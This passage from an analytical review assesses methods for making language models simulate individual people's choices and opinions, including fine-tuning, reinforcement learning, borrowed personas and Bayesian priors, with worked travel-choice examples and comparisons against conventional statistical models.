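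A test on a past national election shows both problems. The direct distribution came closer to the official result than the survey respondents' own reports of their votes did, most likely because the model had memorised the result. When the model simulated each respondent's vote separately, it gave the largest party 88 percent instead of its real 42.6 percent. The personas described people's values, which were almost the same among supporters of two very different parties. They lacked the information needed to tell these supporters apart, and no sampling method could have restored it.

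Özkan found that models give unstable answers when asked for the distribution of opinions in a narrower group. Changing an irrelevant fact in the prompt moved the average opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, more than the 1.13 points from changing a relevant one.

Personas that suit a survey may also behave differently when they have to act. In 60 simulated flight bookings with another model, personas built from the same survey took the cheapest option 80 percent of the time. High-income personas chose comfort more often than middle-income ones (32 percent versus 7 percent), so the model did use income, but price still decided the choice for most personas.

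### Two prompts for the same traveller

The train-or-car example can show what a better prompt should achieve. As before, a quarter of travellers like reading on trains, the rest mildly dislike trains, and the usual train takes 40 minutes.

The first prompt gives only demographics: the traveller is 34, has a degree, earns an average wage and lives in a suburb. The second gives three past trips, all with the usual times and prices, and the traveller took the train each time. In both cases, the model must give the probability of each option. Assume that readers are equally common in every demographic group and that the model has learned how readers and other travellers choose.

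With the first prompt, the chance that this traveller is a reader stays at 0.25. The second allows an update by Bayes' rule. A reader takes the usual train with probability 0.73 and anyone else with probability 0.27, so each train trip multiplies the odds of being a reader by 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7. Three trips multiply them by about 20:

chance of being a reader = (0.25 × 20) / (0.25 × 20 + 0.75) ≈ 0.87

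The chance of taking the train again is then (0.87 × 0.73) + (0.13 × 0.27), or 0.67. The last row of the table repeats the calculation for a day when the train takes 65 minutes.

| Ideal prediction (illustrative) | Demographics | Three past trips by train |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller likes reading on trains | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Takes the usual train | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Takes the train when it needs 65 minutes | 0.07 | 0.16 |

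A model that gives 0.38 for both prompts on a usual day has not used the past trips. One that gives 0.99 for the second has given them too much weight, as the models in the hotel experiment did after three choices of the more expensive room. The slow train is a harder test, because a model that copies the past choices will predict the train when even most readers would drive.

The gain over a whole population is smaller than this one traveller suggests. If every prompt included three usual trips, the best possible predictions of a fourth would match about 65 percent of choices, compared with 62 percent for predictions based on demographics. Repeating each traveller's most frequent past choice would also match about 65 percent. A researcher who tests only the usual trip therefore cannot distinguish a model that has learned a preference from one that repeats past choices. Testing on trips with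 new times and prices can distinguish them, and running the same test with another traveller's three trips in the prompt would show how much of any improvement depends on the traveller's own trips.

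## Corrections that retrain the model or adjust its output

A better prompt leaves the model unchanged, including any wrong assumptions about how people choose. Researchers can also train the model on records of human behaviour or correct its output with a statistical model. Depending on what the training rewards, a simulator can become much better at predicting people in general while getting worse at telling one person from another.

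### Training on what people did

Some of the researchers behind Psych-201 had earlier built Centaur by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on psychology experiments. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, puts the training data at more than 10 million responses from about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each participant's response, given the instructions and everything earlier in the session.

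Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions of people's responses in experiments that were not in its training data (average d = 0.28, standard error = 0.10). This gain was about twice the size of the losses they found from instruction tuning and reasoning training, so further training need not make a model less like people. But Ahn and colleagues found that two digital twins captured less of what set each person apart after fine-tuning.

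The two results are compatible because they use different scores. Negative log-likelihood falls with any improvement in prediction, while the twins' score is calculated after removing what people have in common. Suppose an untuned model gives the car a probability of 0.85 for travellers who like reading on trains and 0.92 for everyone else. It is far too confident, but it rates the readers as less likely to drive. After fine-tuning, it gives the car a probability of 0.62 for everyone. Its average negative log-likelihood falls substantially, from about 0.9 to 0.7, but it no longer distinguishes readers from other travellers.

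The tasks also differed. Centaur predicts a participant's next response from earlier ones in the same experiment, whereas the twins had to apply old survey answers to new questions. Centaur may therefore have learned how to use a person's record as well as how people behave in general. Replacing each participant's earlier responses with somebody else's would show how much of the gain depends on having that participant's own responses.

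Predicting someone's next response is also easier than simulating that person from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. One pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A rule that repeats the player's last choice predicts most rounds correctly, because players rarely switch. But if the rule plays by itself, it tends to stay with the first machine long after the odds have changed.

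Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted the recorded choices, which came from a standard learning model rather than from people, better than an ordinary Llama assistant did. But it adapted less to the swap when it played by itself, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a conventional psychological model was better than Centaur at both predicting people and behaving like them. A company that wants to simulate a whole shopping trip needs a model that can behave like people, because there are no real earlier clicks to keep the simulation accurate.

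Fine-tuning is more reliable at restoring variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two randomly drawn answers to the same question match. If 62 percent of travellers drive, the choices of two travellers match with probability 0.62² + 0.38², or 0.53. If a model gives the car a probability of 0.9, two of its answers match with probability 0.82, about 1.5 times as often. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the four small models they tested typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as survey respondents' answers did. With enough training data, all four models came close to the human rate.

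Fine-tuning does not always improve group averages, though. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built separate models for five countries and found that fine-tuning on survey data could do worse than no fine-tuning. Their own method trained each model on people's choices between chatbot replies, together with invented explanations based on personality, values and culture. It matched national patterns 8.59 percent better than the best alternative, but they did not test it on individual survey respondents.

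Selecting training examples can also remove individual tastes. In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to predict which item a real user had picked from a list. In a first test, about a thousand examples raised accuracy markedly, though larger untuned models still did better on news. To get cleaner data, they then had a strong model write out a decision process for each choice, and kept only the processes that led to the real choice. This should remove accidental clicks, but it probably also removes choices based on unusual tastes, which a simulator of individuals most needs to learn.

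### Rewarding the right next click

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to simulating Amazon shoppers, with 527 sessions by 49 people from the *OPeRA* dataset. At each step, a small Qwen model receives the web page, the shopper's earlier actions, and a persona drawn from surveys and interviews. It then makes several attempts, each time writing a reason and predicting the next action. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, a prediction earns points only if it exactly matches the real action, including which button the shopper clicked or what they typed. Training favours the attempts that scored above the average for that step.

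The best version first went through supervised fine-tuning, which trained it directly on the real sessions. The shoppers had explained only 207 of their 5,856 actions, so Claude wrote the missing reasons.

| Training and persona | Next action exactly right | Purchase or exit predicted (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3% | 41.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.7% | 40.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 35.1% | 66.3 or 75.9 |
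| Both | 39.6% | 79.5 |
| Both, no persona | 37.8% | 59.7 |
| Both, another shopper's persona | 28.9% | 48.4 |

(The paper gives two figures for purchases and exits after supervised fine-tuning.)

The persona contributed little to predicting individual clicks. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, or 16 of the 902 test actions, which could be chance. The persona mattered more for predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. The large drop with another shopper's persona shows that the model used the persona, but not that the persona was very informative, since a model that relies on its persona will also be misled by a wrong one. With only 49 shoppers, the model might even use the persona to identify a particular shopper and apply that shopper's habits from the training data.

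Rewarding exact matches also encourages mode collapse. Suppose a traveller drives on 62 percent of days and a simulator predicts the car with probability *p*. If a match earns 1 point, the expected reward is

0.62*p* + 0.38(1 − *p*) = 0.38 + 0.24*p*

This is highest when *p* is 1, so the best strategy is to predict the car every day. Supervised fine-tuning is instead optimal when *p* is 0.62. A penalty for moving far from the starting model limits the effect in Customer-R1 but does not remove the incentive.

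The researchers tried to protect rare actions by giving them larger rewards. Correctly predicting typed text earned 2,000 points and most kinds of click earned 1,000, but leaving the site earned only 1. With reinforcement learning alone, the model never predicted that a shopper would leave, although shoppers left 40 times in the test data. Under these rewards, guessing a 1,000-point click earns more on average unless leaving is about a thousand times as likely. Starting from supervised fine-tuning largely avoided the problem. A developer who wants simulated shoppers to leave at realistic rates would still do better to reward well-calibrated probabilities.

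### Rewarding the right stance

Exact matching makes little sense for written replies, because the same person might word a reply differently on another day. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, instead reward a model for working out what lay behind a reply. They collected 216,000 replies from 26,000 people, including book reviews, office emails and comments on news videos. For most of these people, a language model summarised up to 20 of their earlier replies into a profile.

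During training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the profile and a new post. It then describes one aspect of the person's likely reaction: a belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or style of communication. For example, it might guess that the person feels sympathy for wildfire victims. GPT-5 mini scores how well each of several such guesses fits the person's real reply. Training also rewards complete replies. When tested, the model reasons about the person's reaction before writing.

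HumanLM scored 16.3 percent higher than the best alternative, averaged over the six kinds of text, but its average score was still low, at 13.2 out of 100. A model rewarded only for the finished reply scored 10.4, and the untrained model scored about 10. Supervised fine-tuning on the real replies did worse than no training, because it taught the model to copy people's tone while often taking the opposite side. HumanLM therefore improves what a simulated person thinks more than how that person writes, but its replies still lack most of what the real ones contain.

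These scores come from Claude Haiku 4.5, a different judge from the one used in training. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked HumanLM first on political posts. Using several judges makes it less likely that HumanLM learned to score well with only one of them, but language models may share a bias toward replies with a clear stance and emotion.

A test with 111 people avoids this problem. Each participant answered some questions about themselves, replied to a Reddit post, and then rated three simulated versions of their own reply. HumanLM's version was rated most similar 41.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 and 27.9 percent for the other two. The test did not include a reply written by another participant for comparison. If most people take the same side on a post, a reply that suits the typical reader will also resemble the participant's own.

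### Borrowing another traveller's preferences

Researchers can also leave the language model unchanged and train a program to choose its personas. Liu, Li and Yin (2025) did this in *Aligning LLM with human travel choices*, using a Swiss survey in which people chose between a train, a car and a proposed high-speed underground line called Swissmetro. GPT-4o read nine choices by each of 250 travellers and rated, from 1 to 10, how much each cared about time, cost, comfort, flexibility, habit and the purpose of the trip. These ratings form a library of 250 personas.

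For a new traveller, the program knows only sex, age, income and whether the person usually travels by car or rail. It draws a persona from the library with probability

P(persona *k*) = exp(λ*s*ₖ) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(λ*sⱼ*)

Here *s*ₖ measures how similar the new traveller's demographic group is to that of the person behind persona *k*, and λ controls how strongly the draw favours similar groups. During training, the program has GPT-4o predict 200 recorded choices using various personas, and it raises the similarity between two groups when a persona borrowed from one leads to the right prediction for a traveller in the other.

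| Method | Predicted share taking Swissmetro (true share: 53.3%) | Individual choices (weighted F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 70.0% | 0.543 |
| GPT-4o with examples of other travellers' choices | 65.0% | 0.594 |
| Logit model | 77.5% | 0.606 |
| Random persona from the same demographic group | 49.7% | 0.657 |
| Learned choice of persona | 51.7% | 0.683 |

Most of the improvement comes simply from using real travellers' preferences. Learning which persona to borrow added only 0.026 to the score, which could be due to chance given that the test had 400 choices.

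The comparison of shares is unfair to the logit model because it apparently counts only each traveller's most likely option, which exaggerates the popular option's share. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where a simulator with average weights assigned all 100 travellers to cars. Adding up the logit model's probabilities across travellers would probably have given much more realistic shares.

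The method can give planners a more realistic population by restoring differences between travellers, but it cannot identify who has which preferences. Two people of the same sex, age, income and travel group have the same chance of receiving each persona, even if only one of them likes reading on trains.

### Treating the model's guess as a starting point

*Agentic-Priors* uses a statistical model, rather than the language model, to learn from the person's own choices. The language model gives a single estimate of something it can reason about, such as how much this traveller would pay to save an hour. Software converts that estimate into attribute weights, each with a range of uncertainty, and uses them as a prior. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each real choice, so the initial estimate matters less as evidence accumulates, as in the shrinkage formula.

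Take the train-or-car traveller again. Suppose the language model estimates that this person would pay 30 to save an hour and has no preference between train and car when time and cost are equal. With a cost weight of −0.20, the time weight is

−0.20 × 30 / 60 = −0.10 per minute,

which is the average weight from before. Let *b* be the traveller's extra liking for trains. The prior puts it at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, only *b* will change here, although the real method updates all the weights.

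The traveller now takes the usual train. Without *b*, the train is 0.5 behind the car, so the probability of this choice is

P(train | *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 − *b*))

By Bayes' rule, the most probable value of *b* is the one that maximises ln P(train | *b*) − *b*²/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*b* = 1 − P(train | *b*)

The solution is *b* = 0.5, where train and car are equally attractive. One trip therefore raises the chance of taking the usual train from 0.38 to 0.50. After three train trips, *b* is about 1.08 and the chance is 0.64. After 100 trips, 73 of them by train, *b* reaches 1.42, close to the reader's true value of 1.5.

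A bad guess slows this down, but its effect is temporary. Suppose the language model assumed that a suburban driver dislikes trains and set *b* to −1. Reaching 0.5 would then take three train trips, compared with one from the neutral guess.

*Agentic-Priors* tested the method on 100 people from each of seven datasets. The table shows accuracy before the software was given any of the person's choices. The last column shows the accuracy of hierarchical Bayes, a conventional method that uses other people's choices on the same task to learn how preferences vary.

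| Choices | No information | Language model, task only | Language model, with facts about the person | Other people's choices and the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| New cars, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
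| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The language model clearly provides useful information about these choices, although the two largest gains are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing in those cases. Adding facts about the person improved accuracy in three datasets and lowered it in the other four. The drop was statistically significant only for credit cards, where the facts were age, gender and income, and the model's inferences from them were apparently wrong.

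The language model's uncertainty ranges were also far too narrow. In the Swiss data, the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the method could learn properly from people's choices, so they used a fixed range instead.

The initial accuracy advantage over starting with no information disappeared after one observed choice for London trips, electric cars and beer. Hierarchical Bayes stayed more accurate throughout, partly because it also estimates which preferences go together. If people who dislike transfers also tend to dislike walking, one choice gives information about both.

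The paper also calculates how many people a company would have to survey to match the language model's guess. It would need between about 6 and 40 people if judged by the quality of the probabilities. If judged by accuracy, it would need at most about 6 in every dataset except beer, where it would need about 65. A company with a new product and no data can gain from the guess, but after surveying a few dozen customers it will usually do better with their answers.

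### A separate model for each kind of person

Dahiya's mixture of minds, called Anacreon, replaces one general simulator with 400 specialised ones. A program first learns to recognise authors by their writing, placing texts by the same person close together and texts by different people far apart. It then groups a large collection of public texts around people who have written a lot. A separate adapter, a set of extra weights for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, is trained on each group's texts. A language model also extracts survey questions and answers from the texts for training and testing. The newest fifth of each group's records is held back for testing.

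Dahiya, who works at Semilattice, built this version of Anacreon for one of the company's customers to simulate small merchants who take card payments in person. The typical group scored 0.775 on the accuracy measure used for digital twins, compared with 0.717 to 0.748 in earlier studies. Those studies used different people and questions, so the difference does not show that Anacreon is better. Random answers scored 0.629 in the Columbia mega-study.

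On a five-point scale, 0.775 means an average error of 0.9 points. Dahiya also reports a typical standard deviation of about 1.85 points for the errors. If the questions did use five points, these figures imply that the model was right about three-quarters of the time and that most of its errors were almost complete reversals, such as predicting strong agreement from someone who strongly disagrees. For the groups it predicted worst, the model did little better than random guessing.

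A simulator may get the direction of an answer right without information about the individual. Most merchants probably dislike high card fees, so a simulator that assigns this view to everyone can answer many questions about fees correctly. Comparing its score with the score from predicting each question's average human answer would show whether it captures individual differences, but a question extracted from one merchant's post usually has only one human answer, so it has no meaningful average. Each adapter is also trained on a whole group, so at best it represents a type of merchant.

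### New people and new questions

| Method | Needed from each person | Test on new people | Test on new questions | Conventional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Earlier responses in the session | Yes | Yes, new experiments | Beat specialised models on trained tasks, lost on a new one |
| Customer-R1 | Survey, interview and earlier clicks | No separate result | New steps in similar sessions | None |
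| HumanLM | Up to 20 earlier replies | Yes, 111 people | Yes, new posts | None |
| Learned personas | Four demographic facts | Yes | New times and prices in the same survey | Beat a logit model |
| *Agentic-Priors* | Nothing at first, then choices | Yes | New tasks without retraining | Lost to hierarchical Bayes |
| Mixture of minds | Public texts, pooled with similar authors | No separate result | Newer texts | Random answers only |

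Fine-tuned models seem to predict answers from new people more easily than answers to new questions. Park and colleagues' model did well on new people, but it had trained on other people's answers to the same questions. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that had been fine-tuned on 170 social-science experiments, and its de-meaned R² on 40 new ones was only 1.8 percent. A model can learn from other respondents that frequent readers tend to choose the train, but learning a rule that also predicts which sunscreen those readers will buy is much harder.

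This limits the commercial value of fine-tuning for individual predictions. Fine-tuning works best when a company already has many customers' answers to the question, but then ridge regression or hierarchical Bayes is cheap and often predicts just as well. For a new question, a few of the person's own choices are the most dependable source of information about that person. Of the methods in the table, only *Agentic-Priors* was tested against a conventional model for how quickly it learns from such choices.
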